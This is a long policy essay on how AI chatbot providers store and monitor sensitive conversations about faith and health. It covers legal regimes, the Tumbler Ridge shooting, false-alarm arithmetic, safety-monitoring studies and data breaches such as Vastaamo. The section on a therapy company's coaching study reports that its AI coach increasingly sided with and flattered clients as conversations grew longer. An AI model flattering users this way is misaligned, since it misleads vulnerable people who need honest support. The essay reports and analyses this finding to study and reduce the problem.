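In the UK, ten AI developers changed their data practices or promised to do so after scrutiny by the ICO (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 8 October). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The companies promised to explain more clearly how they train models on personal information and to make it easier for people to use their rights. The ICO accepts that nobody has found a way to remove someone's details from a finished model. These commitments concern training, so they do not settle whether a provider may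 store a message about a lost faith in case it later proves relevant to safety.

### How American law differs

A company in the EU must justify storing a message that reveals a user's religion or health. In the United States, it may usually store the message unless a particular law forbids it. HIPAA does not cover most consumer chatbots because its protection depends on who holds the information, regardless of what the information reveals. It would protect a message sent through a hospital's patient portal, or to a chatbot that a company runs on the hospital's behalf, but not the same message typed into ordinary ChatGPT. When patients copy their medical records into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA does not protect that copy either. Zweifel-Keegan notes that some companies encourage people to share more health information, and cites ChatGPT Health as an example.

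The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers part of this gap by acting against unfair or deceptive business practices. A provider that promises to delete chats after 30 days but keeps them longer risks a case. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires some health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. The rule could cover a chatbot that combines a user's medical records from several sources, but probably not a general-purpose one. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain for a study how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they use what people write. It did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

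Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects health information that HIPAA doesn't cover, including health facts that a company infers. Companies need consent to collect this information unless it is necessary to provide something the consumer has requested, and consumers can sue. The Act would cover the user's diagnosis but not, on its own, the fact that they stopped praying. Its exceptions include preventing fraud, harassment and crime, but not preventing suicide, so a provider would have to argue that safety logs are a necessary part of the service.

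A 2025 Utah law bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling users' identifiable health information or what they type, or sharing either with third parties, with narrow exceptions. It applies only to chatbots that a company presents as offering therapy, or that a reasonable person would expect to provide it, so it would usually not cover a general chatbot. The law sets no limit on how long the supplier may keep the conversations.

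For religion, users depend mainly on the general privacy laws that around twenty states have passed. Most classify data revealing religious beliefs as sensitive, but protections vary. Virginia requires consent but also allows a company to take immediate steps to protect someone's life or physical safety, without the GDPR's condition that the person be incapable of consenting. Maryland allows companies to collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested, and bans its sale.

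California law lets people limit how companies use sensitive information, including their religious beliefs. The right applies only if the company collects the information to infer characteristics about the person. A chatbot company could therefore store the message about prayer without being subject to the limit, unless it used the message to build a profile of the user's faith. Some European lawyers want to read almost the same distinction into Article 9.

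Few legislators have dealt with chatbot logs directly. Zweifel-Keegan found dozens of state bills on chatbot safety but less on privacy. The Consumer Federation of America's model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, raises questions that most of those bills leave out, such as whether users may see their own logs and when the government may obtain them.

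## How much harm monitoring has caught and missed

Under European law, a provider has to show that it needs the sensitive conversations it keeps. For safety logs, that need depends on whether monitoring prevents harm, and there is little public evidence either way. The best-documented case is a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had noticed the future attacker eight months earlier but did not tell the police.

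### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school, injured around two dozen other people and killed herself, Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

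The user had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and staff had reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

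About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The letter does not mention that staff disagreed. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

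Lawyers for the victims also allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that public relations played no part in the decision and that Chris Lehane, the executive the lawyers blame, was not involved.

On either account, OpenAI had the messages and its staff had read them. Storing more text, or storing it for longer, would not have changed the June 2025 decision, which depended on the company's rule about when to call the police and on how managers applied it. The staff needed the conversation only while they were debating it.

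Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, so the ban failed too. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after she was publicly named as the attacker. A longer archive of conversations would probably not have helped much, because a provider mainly needs account details, such as a phone number or payment card, to recognise a returning user. The ban may even have made her harder to watch, since she moved from an account that staff knew about to one they did not.

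Older text became important after the attack, when the police had to reconstruct what the shooter had written. OpenAI gave them the second account. But British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company refused to share the shooter's chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The refusal supports the objection that logs serve the company more than the public.

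Nobody can know whether a referral would have stopped her. A call in June would have told the police about violent messages eight months before the shooting, but they would still have had to decide what to do. Sam Altman nevertheless apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the victims' lawsuits, arguing that much of the evidence about what caused the attack is in the province, along with the police, mental health workers and school officials involved (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

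### When a provider may or must call the police

OpenAI had already loosened its rule for referring users before the letter to Solomon. Its staff can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that under this rule OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The basic test has hardly changed, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But staff now need less evidence to conclude that a risk meets that test. This change did not require OpenAI to store more text.

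The Canadian government also wanted OpenAI to apply the lesson to old cases. In March 2026, Solomon asked Altman to recheck every message the company had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI could do this only for conversations it still had. The request is a reason to keep flagged text for about a year, but it does not justify keeping other users' text.

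The government then introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, a chatbot covered by the bill would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Providers would also have to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and statistics on those notifications, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. As of 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

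The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that the bill's "crisis services" could include the police, giving them access to private chats. This probably misreads the duty, which is to direct the user to a service. Osler's summary mentions no requirement for the chatbot to send the conversation anywhere. The duty to publish statistics could still encourage companies to refer too many people. If a provider reports no referrals and one of its users then attacks a school, the public will blame the provider, whereas few people will hear about an unnecessary police visit.

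The Stored Communications Act allows a company to give police the contents of a conversation if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. But no American law requires the company to report such a threat, as Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Van Dort proposes a duty to report serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take the decision away from a company worried about its reputation, but more strangers would read the conversations.

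### Florida, Strasbourg and the missing statistics

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Bond reports that the accused man allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice and that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Bond mentions no alert to the police before the attack. If ChatGPT did help him, a live check could have blocked its answers without storing anything. Proving afterwards what it told him requires a copy of the chat, from OpenAI or his own devices.

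Christakis uses both shootings and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg to show what is at stake when companies decide whether to report a conversation. Such a call-out may save a life if the user meant what they wrote, but if they were venting or writing fiction, it brings armed officers to the home of someone who has done nothing wrong. An outsider would need to know what the user wrote and what the police found to judge such a case.

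Companies rarely publish how much harm their monitoring catches or misses. Christakis found that their criteria for referral, the number of cases and their error rates are "almost entirely outside public view". According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, and some staff wanted it to refer more, while its legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that is one referral a year for every 27 to 53 million users, but nobody has published how many of those users were dangerous.

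OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its report for that period. Authorities initiated these requests, so the figures do not show how often OpenAI's own monitoring found a threat.

### Why an accurate check still produces mostly false alarms

OpenAI's reluctance to call the police looks worse in hindsight than it may have in June 2025. Many people write about guns, for example in fiction or out of fear, and very few go on to shoot anyone. When a danger is this rare, even a very accurate check will mostly flag harmless people.

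An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. An automated check catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million | 99,999,900 |

About 0.1% of the alarms are correct (99 ÷ (99 + 100,000)), so the check flags roughly 1,000 harmless people for every attacker it finds. To make half of its alarms correct, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand harmless users to about one in a million.

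Human reviewers can remove most of these errors. If each alarm takes five minutes to read, 100,000 alarms take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for around five people. A large company can easily afford that. The loss of privacy is more serious than the expense, because strangers will have read the private conversations of 100,000 harmless people.

Suppose the reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms and recognise 90% of the attackers. They would refer about 1,000 harmless people and 89 attackers to the police, so roughly one police visit in twelve would be to someone dangerous. Some people would consider that acceptable if it prevented 89 attacks. But real reviewers might do worse, because nearly everything they read would be harmless. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled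 to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes.

OpenAI's process is broadly similar. Automated tools flag an account, trained staff read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and a small number of cases go to a more detailed investigation. OpenAI gives no figures for how many cases reach each stage, so outsiders can't tell how closely it matches the invented example. Reviewers need some stored text, because a single violent sentence may come from a short story, but the company could delete the chats they dismiss.

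### Prayer, grief and scrupulosity

False alarms are probably more common among people whose ordinary language resembles a warning sign. In the Bible, Elijah asks God to take his life, and Psalm 137 blesses whoever dashes Babylon's infants against the rocks. Someone who quotes these passages for a sermon uses some of the same words as a person in danger. A widow may write that she longs to be with her husband again. People with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that centres on sin or morality, may repeatedly confess to violent or blasphemous thoughts that horrify them.

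An overall error rate can hide this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 million of the 100 million users are devout, and that the check wrongly flags 1% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. The check would produce 100,000 false alarms about devout users and 90,000 about the other 90 million. The company could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 0.19%, even though a devout user would be ten times as likely as anyone else to have a stranger read their chats.

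It is unknown whether real checks behave this way. Neither OpenAI's account of its monitoring nor the coaching study by Scult and colleagues gives an error rate for religious speech. The closest evidence is from the coaching study, in which clinicians noticed that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with symptoms like those of a panic attack to crisis services. After the company adjusted the system, its tests showed fewer false alarms and no worse detection of real danger. Frightened language had triggered false alarms, and a scrupulous person's fear of damnation could plausibly do the same.

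A provider could measure the problem without storing users' prayers. It could ask clergy and clinicians to write examples of lament, mourning and obsessive confession, mix in invented messages from people in serious danger, and count the errors for each group. Agreeing on the right answers would be harder. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others cared more about keeping the person engaged or about cultural context. A priest and a psychiatrist might disagree even more about a user who says God is punishing them.

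The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A widow can ignore a crisis number she does not need. Bill C-34's rule that the chatbot must interrupt the conversation could do more harm, since a person with scrupulosity might take the interruption as proof that their thought was dangerous. The most serious response is a police visit, which Van Dort warns can startle people and escalate into serious harm. Providers should be more certain before they take more drastic action.

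### Monitoring for suicide and psychosis

Suicidal planning is far more common than planning a massacre, so a larger share of the alarms would be correct. If OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users applied to the 100 million users in the example, 150,000 people would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The same check would correctly flag 148,500 of them and wrongly flag about 99,850 other users. About 60% of its alarms would therefore be correct, compared with 0.1% for attackers. The first response can also be mild, such as a gentle question or a crisis number. Both differences make automated monitoring much easier to defend for suicide than for mass violence.

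False positives alone could account for OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania. A check that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would report 0.1% even if no users showed such signs. The estimate is meaningful only if OpenAI's check makes far fewer mistakes than that, or if the company corrected for them. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its monitoring gives no newer estimate, and Peart and colleagues still used the October figures in their 2026 study. A live check can produce such a count without stored chats, but testing the check for errors requires them.

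Companies have published more about how well their models respond. Peart and colleagues note that in OpenAI's own tests, compliance with its rules for replying to users with delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 93% with GPT-5. They suspect that such tests are too easy, because many present the distress clearly in a single message. In real conversations, a person may mention poor sleep while asking for a recipe and say something stranger ten messages later.

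The researchers and three community mental health support workers wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages and gives five hints that something is wrong. The support workers decided what a good reply would be, from suggesting support to pausing the task. The researchers then ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models, putting the same five hints either all in the last message or spread across the conversation.

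| Models | Good replies, hints in one message | Good replies, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The earlier messages were in the models' context, so missing text cannot explain the failures. Most of the models did not connect the hints. If the Sunday school teacher had mentioned the loss of faith, the sleepless nights and the pointlessness of everything while asking for help with a lesson plan, most of these models would probably just have written the lesson plan. The large gap between the Claude models and the others suggests that better training could help a great deal without storing more data.

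However, Peart and colleagues tested the models' replies in scripted conversations. A separate safety check running alongside the chatbot might have flagged what the replies did not address.

Trained people with access to records also miss a great deal. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Sensible judgements can still produce this result, because when most patients are at low risk, many of the deaths will occur in that large group. But the result is a reason to doubt that a longer archive of conversations would let a chatbot company predict suicide reliably.

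### 350,000 coaching conversations

Scult and colleagues describe one of the few systems that combine a live check with later review by clinicians. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers clients an AI coach to use between sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it over ten months.

While the coach writes its reply, a second language model checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is minor, the system asks the client how they are and offers resources. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. This check needs the current conversation and some context about the client, but it could work without a permanent log.

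The later review does need stored text. Another model scores every conversation, and clinicians then read a selection, prioritizing safety alerts and reading long or low-scoring chats more often. They confirmed problems in low-scoring chats at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. They were less likely to consider a low-scoring chat a problem if the live check had already intervened, because the intervention had often improved the conversation.

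Reading whole conversations also revealed a fault that checking single messages would probably have missed. When clients complained about other people, the coach increasingly sided with them as the conversation went on. The clinicians attributed this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the coach could see. This finding from stored conversations led Grow Therapy to give the coach less of that history, and the coach then flattered clients less.

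These results are encouraging, but Scult and colleagues do not report how many dangerous conversations the live check missed, how often it raised a false alarm, or whether it prevented any suicides. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy. Its clients already have a therapist who can respond to an alert and may view their chats. Most people who tell ChatGPT about a crisis of faith have no such therapist, and many would not want one reading their chats.

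Besides the flagged chats, the clinicians read a random sample of those that no check had flagged, a step that would suit any provider. Without such a sample, a company can count its false alarms but has no systematic way to find the people its check missed. The company can keep the sample small and delete it after review, so it needs no permanent archive. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With one attacker per million users, as in the invented example, the same sample would almost certainly include no attackers.

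## Breaches of therapy, prayer and chatbot records

A conversation that a provider keeps for safety review can leak. Thieves have stolen intimate records, and companies have sold them, shared them with advertisers or left them exposed online. The theft of patient notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, shows most clearly what can happen to the people whose records are exposed.

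### The blackmail of Vastaamo's patients

Vastaamo ran 25 clinics and also treated patients for Finland's public health system. Its database contained names, home addresses, social security numbers and therapists' notes on each session, some of which described affairs or suicide attempts. A chatbot's log can be more revealing because it contains the person's own words.

Vastaamo's database had no firewall from November 2017 to March 2019, and its main administrator account had no password, according to *Psykoterapiakeskus Vastaamo*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's register of GDPR fines. Anyone who found the server online could copy everything on it. A court later found that Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finnish hacker with earlier convictions, had done so in November 2018. In March 2019 an attacker deleted the whole database and left a ransom message, Hård af Segerstad (2026) reports in *From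 GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence*. Vastaamo's logs were too poor to show exactly when the intrusions happened.

The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator and requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Finland's data protection authority concluded that Vastaamo must have known by March 2019 that the records had disappeared and that an outsider might have them, according to the EDPB's *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (2022). Vastaamo reported the attack a year and a half later, in September 2020, and told the public in October. With an earlier warning, patients could have guarded against identity theft and chosen what to tell their families, though the notes would not have been recovered.

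The blackmailer first demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from the company. When it did not pay, he published the notes of at least 300 patients, including politicians and police officers, on a hidden website. He then emailed patients and asked each for €200, rising to €500 after 24 hours. In FBC News' *From teenage cyber-thug to Europe’s most wanted* (2024), a BBC report, Tiina Parikka recalls getting one of these emails. The sender had her name and social security number, and she first noticed how polite he was.

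More than 24,000 people reported such demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. Kivimäki published the data of about 33,000 people, according to the Finnish newspaper Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026).

Even the list of patients was sensitive. Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether a leak includes their email address, lets only the owner of an address search for it in the entry *Vastaamo Data Breach*. Otherwise an employer or spouse could have used the site to find out who had been in therapy.

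### What happened to the victims

Dissent (2024) reports in *Vastaamo victims' lawyer* that during the trial in 2024, the victims' lawyer Jenni Raiskio said relatives of people who had killed themselves after the leak had contacted her firm. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review that also analysed social media posts, links the blackmail to one patient's suicide. Blackmailing thousands of people in therapy is plainly dangerous, but neither source can establish how many deaths the leak caused, because some of the patients were already at risk of suicide and a lawyer seeking compensation has a reason to stress the worst outcomes.

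The same review found that some patients decided against therapy because they feared a breach. This supports Justice Stevens's argument in *Jaffee* that people need confidentiality to seek help, though social media posts cannot show how common the reaction is.

A leak can also harm people who never used the service. *Cybersecurity*, a paper on digital mental health, gives the example of a patient who names an abuser in a therapy session. If the notes become public, the abuser may read them. Chatbot logs carry the same risk.

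Victims have received little money. Piiroinen's *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* (2026) reports that Finland's Insurance Court set compensation for suffering at €1,000 to €2,000, depending on how sensitive the therapy records were. Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026) reports that the court raised the awards of 11 victims. Lawyers for about 3,500 victims had argued for more, as teiss's *Thousands of Vastaamo leak victims seek higher compensation amid ongoing legal battle* describes. A victim who wants the higher sum presumably has to let officials see what the notes contain.

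### Who paid for the Vastaamo breach

Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo €608,000 in December 2021. Roschier (2022), a Finnish law firm, calculated that this was 4.16% of the company's 2020 turnover and called it the highest GDPR fine in Finland up to then. The fine comes to about €18 per patient, less than a tenth of what the blackmailer demanded from each of them. Vastaamo had gone bankrupt that February, and a fine ranks behind all other claims in a Finnish bankruptcy. The ranking protected any compensation for victims, but the authority may have collected nothing.

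The former chief executive, Ville Tapio, received a three-month suspended sentence in 2023 because the company had neither encrypted the records nor replaced patients' names with codes. The Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted him in December 2025. As Hård af Segerstad explains, the judges held that the GDPR lists these measures only as examples and that Finnish health law did not require them at the time. They also held that the criminal offence did not cover failing to report a breach. Prosecutors could still seek leave to appeal. If legislators want executives to be personally liable for losing intimate conversations, they will probably have to specify the required security measures in the law.

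Kivimäki denied the attack throughout. A district court sentenced him to six years and three months in 2024, and the Court of Appeal raised this to six years and eleven months in February 2026. The Record reports that the judges thought the crimes deserved the maximum sentence, but took off one month because he had reached compensation agreements with some victims. On 13 July 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, which made the conviction final. He was already free because the Court of Appeal had released him in September 2025 after his long pretrial detention. Police issued a wanted notice to have him serve the rest of his sentence, and his lawyer believed he was abroad.

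A firewall and a password would probably have prevented the theft. Other measures, such as deleting old notes, can limit the damage once an intruder is inside, but Vastaamo could hardly have deleted its notes because Finnish law generally requires clinics to keep patient records until 12 years after the patient's death. Chatbot companies have no comparable duty. Deletion also helps only if it happens before the theft. Kivimäki copied the notes almost two years before he used them, and erasing Vastaamo's records in between would not have affected his copy.

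Encrypting the disks would not have stopped him either, because a database decrypts its contents for anyone logged in as administrator. Vastaamo could have encrypted the notes with keys kept on another system, and stored names and contact details separately. An intruder would then have had to break into more than one system to email patients about their therapy.

### BetterHelp and Cerebral

BetterHelp and Cerebral, two American online mental health companies, gave information about their own patients to advertising platforms. No hacker was involved.

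People who signed up for BetterHelp answered questions about topics like depression and suicidal thoughts, and the company promised to keep the answers private. In a 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had shared users' email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire information with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. In 2017 and 2018, BetterHelp uploaded more than seven million email addresses to Facebook, which matched over four million of them to Facebook accounts. BetterHelp had left most decisions about these uploads to a junior marketing analyst, a recent graduate with little training in protecting health information.

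BetterHelp also ran Faithful Counseling, a service for Christians. An email address from that service's client list could therefore suggest both a person's religion and a mental health problem, even without any record of their therapy sessions. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC divided the money among about 800,000 customers, an average of less than $10 each.

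In 2024, the FTC alleged that Cerebral had shared data about nearly 3.2 million people, including names, medical histories and prescriptions, with companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. It did so through tracking tools, code that reports what visitors do on a website or app. Cerebral also sent more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards that could reveal their treatment to anyone who saw them. It let some former employees keep access to medical records.

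Cerebral agreed to pay $5.1 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty. The FTC suspended all but $2 million of the penalty because the company could not afford the full amount. The order banned Cerebral from using health information for most advertising and required it to set and publish retention periods.

Better encryption would have done little in either case, because the companies had legitimate access to the data and chose to send it out. Rules on what staff may upload and which outside code may run on a page would have helped much more. These rules also matter for chatbots, whose data have already leaked through trackers, among other ways, according to Christakis. A tracker on the page where the Sunday school teacher types could send information to an advertiser before any retention period begins.

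### Location data from prayer and dating apps

An app can reveal someone's religion without recording anything they say about it. Muslim Pro, which reminds users of prayer times and shows the direction of Mecca, had been downloaded more than 98 million times when the technology site Motherboard investigated it in November 2020. Motherboard found that the app sent users' locations to X-Mode, a data broker whose customers included US military contractors. Most of those users were presumably Muslim, so anyone who knew which app the locations came from could infer the users' religion.

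It is unclear how many people's locations reached the military, or whether anyone came to harm. Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode. In January 2024 the FTC announced an order banning X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship, but it did not fine them.

Muslim Pro needs a location to calculate prayer times, but the phone can do this calculation itself. If the app had never sent users' locations to the data broker X-Mode, X-Mode could not have sold them. Encrypting the data in transit would have protected it from eavesdroppers, but X-Mode would still have been able to read and sell it.

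In July 2021 the general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops resigned after The Pillar, a Catholic news site, contacted the bishops about his use of Grindr, a dating app for gay men. The Pillar had obtained commercial data that linked locations to code numbers for individual phones. The data contained no names, but one phone had repeatedly been at the bishops' headquarters, their staff residence and his family's lake house. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that a group of conservative Catholics in Denver had spent at least $4 million on app data to identify priests who used dating apps and shared its findings with bishops.

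The official sued Grindr in 2024. Norway's data protection authority had separately fined the company 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. The authority treated the mere fact that someone used Grindr as special category data. By the same reasoning, data showing that someone uses a prayer app or a chatbot built for one faith could also be special category data.

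The Pillar identified the priest's phone from a pattern of places covering parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020. If the broker had deleted each location after a few days, much of that pattern would have disappeared before anyone could buy it. Conversation logs also become easier to trace to a person as they accumulate.

### Open databases and public links

Most of the best-known chatbot exposures required no sophisticated attack. Wiz, a cloud security company, found DeepSeek's database while routinely checking what DeepSeek had left open to the internet. Fast Company reported on the shared ChatGPT conversations, and Forbes reported on the shared Grok conversations. 404 Media, a technology site, reported an independent researcher's findings about the app Chat & Ask AI. Two other researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, discovered the problem with Bondu, a talking toy for children.

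| Service | When it became public | Records exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including readable chats and secret keys | A database that required no login |
| ChatGPT | July 2025 | Thousands of shared chats in Google results; one researcher collected nearly 100,000 | An option that let search engines find shared chats |
| Grok | August 2025 | More than 370,000 shared chats | A share button that created pages search engines could find |
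| Chat & Ask AI | January 2026 | About 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | Wrong settings on a database hosted with Google |
| Bondu | January 2026 | More than 50,000 chats with children | A company website that accepted any Google account |

The DeepSeek entries went back only to 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz found them, so a 30-day retention period would have deleted none of them. They were technical logs, which engineers use to find faults, so a retention rule that covers only the chat history users see would not delete them either. Providers should keep conversation text out of technical logs or delete it from them within days. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not say whether anyone else had already copied the contents.

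OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to tick a box before search engines could find a shared chat, but many people apparently did not understand the consequences. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so of the Fast Company report and worked to remove the chats from search results, but it could not delete copies people had already made. Forbes found that Grok did not warn users that search engines could find their shared chats. Some of the Grok chats contained medical or psychological questions. Links that expired after a week and stayed hidden from search engines would have limited the damage in both cases. Encryption would not have helped, since a public page has to be readable.

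Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper", an app that passes users' messages to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and stores its own copy. Those messages reportedly included requests for help with suicide notes. Codeway, the app's maker, heard from the researcher and within hours fixed the settings that had exposed the messages. Correct settings would have prevented the exposure, and a short retention period would have reduced the number of messages exposed per person.

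Shorter retention might have reduced the number of people exposed much less than the amount of data stolen. If a service deletes chats after 30 days, a single theft yields about 8% of what a year's archive would contain, assuming steady use. But someone who uses the chatbot every week will still be in the stolen file, so the breach will still reveal that they use the service.

Bondu's toy kept records of children's names, birthdays and family members to personalize its conversations, and parents could read the chats through a website. The company took the site offline within minutes of the researchers' warning and restored it with proper logins the next day. If the company had stored the chats only on parents' devices, a mistake on its website would have exposed far less.

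No regulator appears to have fined DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI over these incidents. There is no well-documented case of someone blackmailing chatbot users on the scale of the Vastaamo breach. Researchers and journalists reported these incidents, and they had no interest in extortion.

### How safe the largest providers' records are

There is no publicly known theft of large numbers of chats from the main storage systems of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These companies can afford large security teams, and it would be unfair to assume that they protect conversations as badly as Vastaamo protected its therapy notes.

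Known incidents at chatbot companies have been smaller. In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. It also exposed some payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. In November 2025 an attacker stole the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of OpenAI's business and developer customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. The attacker got no chats, because OpenAI had not sent Mixpanel any.

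This record is only partly reassuring. A Vastaamo patient in January 2020 would also have heard of no breach, although the thief had held the notes for over a year. A company with poor access logs may also fail to notice a theft.

The record is also short. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have been open to the public for about 11 years combined. If each had a 5% chance of a major theft every year, there would still be a 57% chance of seeing none in that time (0.95¹¹). Even with a yearly risk of 24%, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The real risk may be far below either figure, but 11 years without a major theft are too few to prove it.

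Retention time matters a great deal if the annual risk of a major theft is near 5%. A conversation kept for five years would then have about a 23% chance of being on the server during a theft, compared with about 0.4% for one deleted after 30 days. These figures assume that the risk stays constant and that a thief takes everything. Weaker assumptions would lower both figures, but the five-year conversation would still be much more exposed.

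A secure provider also cannot protect the copies that other companies keep. Codeway exposed the messages of people who used Claude or GPT models inside Chat & Ask AI, whatever precautions Anthropic or OpenAI had taken. Attackers can also reach a user's history through the user's own account. In 2023 the security firm Group-IB reported finding ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices for sale on criminal marketplaces. Anyone who bought a working login could read whatever the user had not deleted. A second login step, such as a code sent to the user's phone, would block many of these buyers, and automatic deletion would reduce what the others could read.

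## Courts, police and buyers who obtain conversations lawfully

A provider with perfect security may still have to give up its users' conversations. A court can order the provider to hand them to an opponent in a lawsuit, and police can demand them with a warrant. If the company goes bankrupt, a buyer can acquire them with the rest of the business. Privacy policies usually allow for all of this, but a user who presses "delete" may believe that doing so prevents it.

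### The order that suspended deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models. The newspaper also claimed that ChatGPT repeated passages from those articles, and the evidence for that was in users' conversations. In January 2025 the Times and other publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep its logs. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the chats that mentioned their articles.

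On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence dispute, ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order covered the chats of a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the case, including deleted and temporary chats, whereas most legal holds cover the records of people involved in a dispute. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI did not tell users until 5 June. Someone who confided a loss of faith in late May and deleted the chat that night had no reason to doubt that it would be gone within 30 days.

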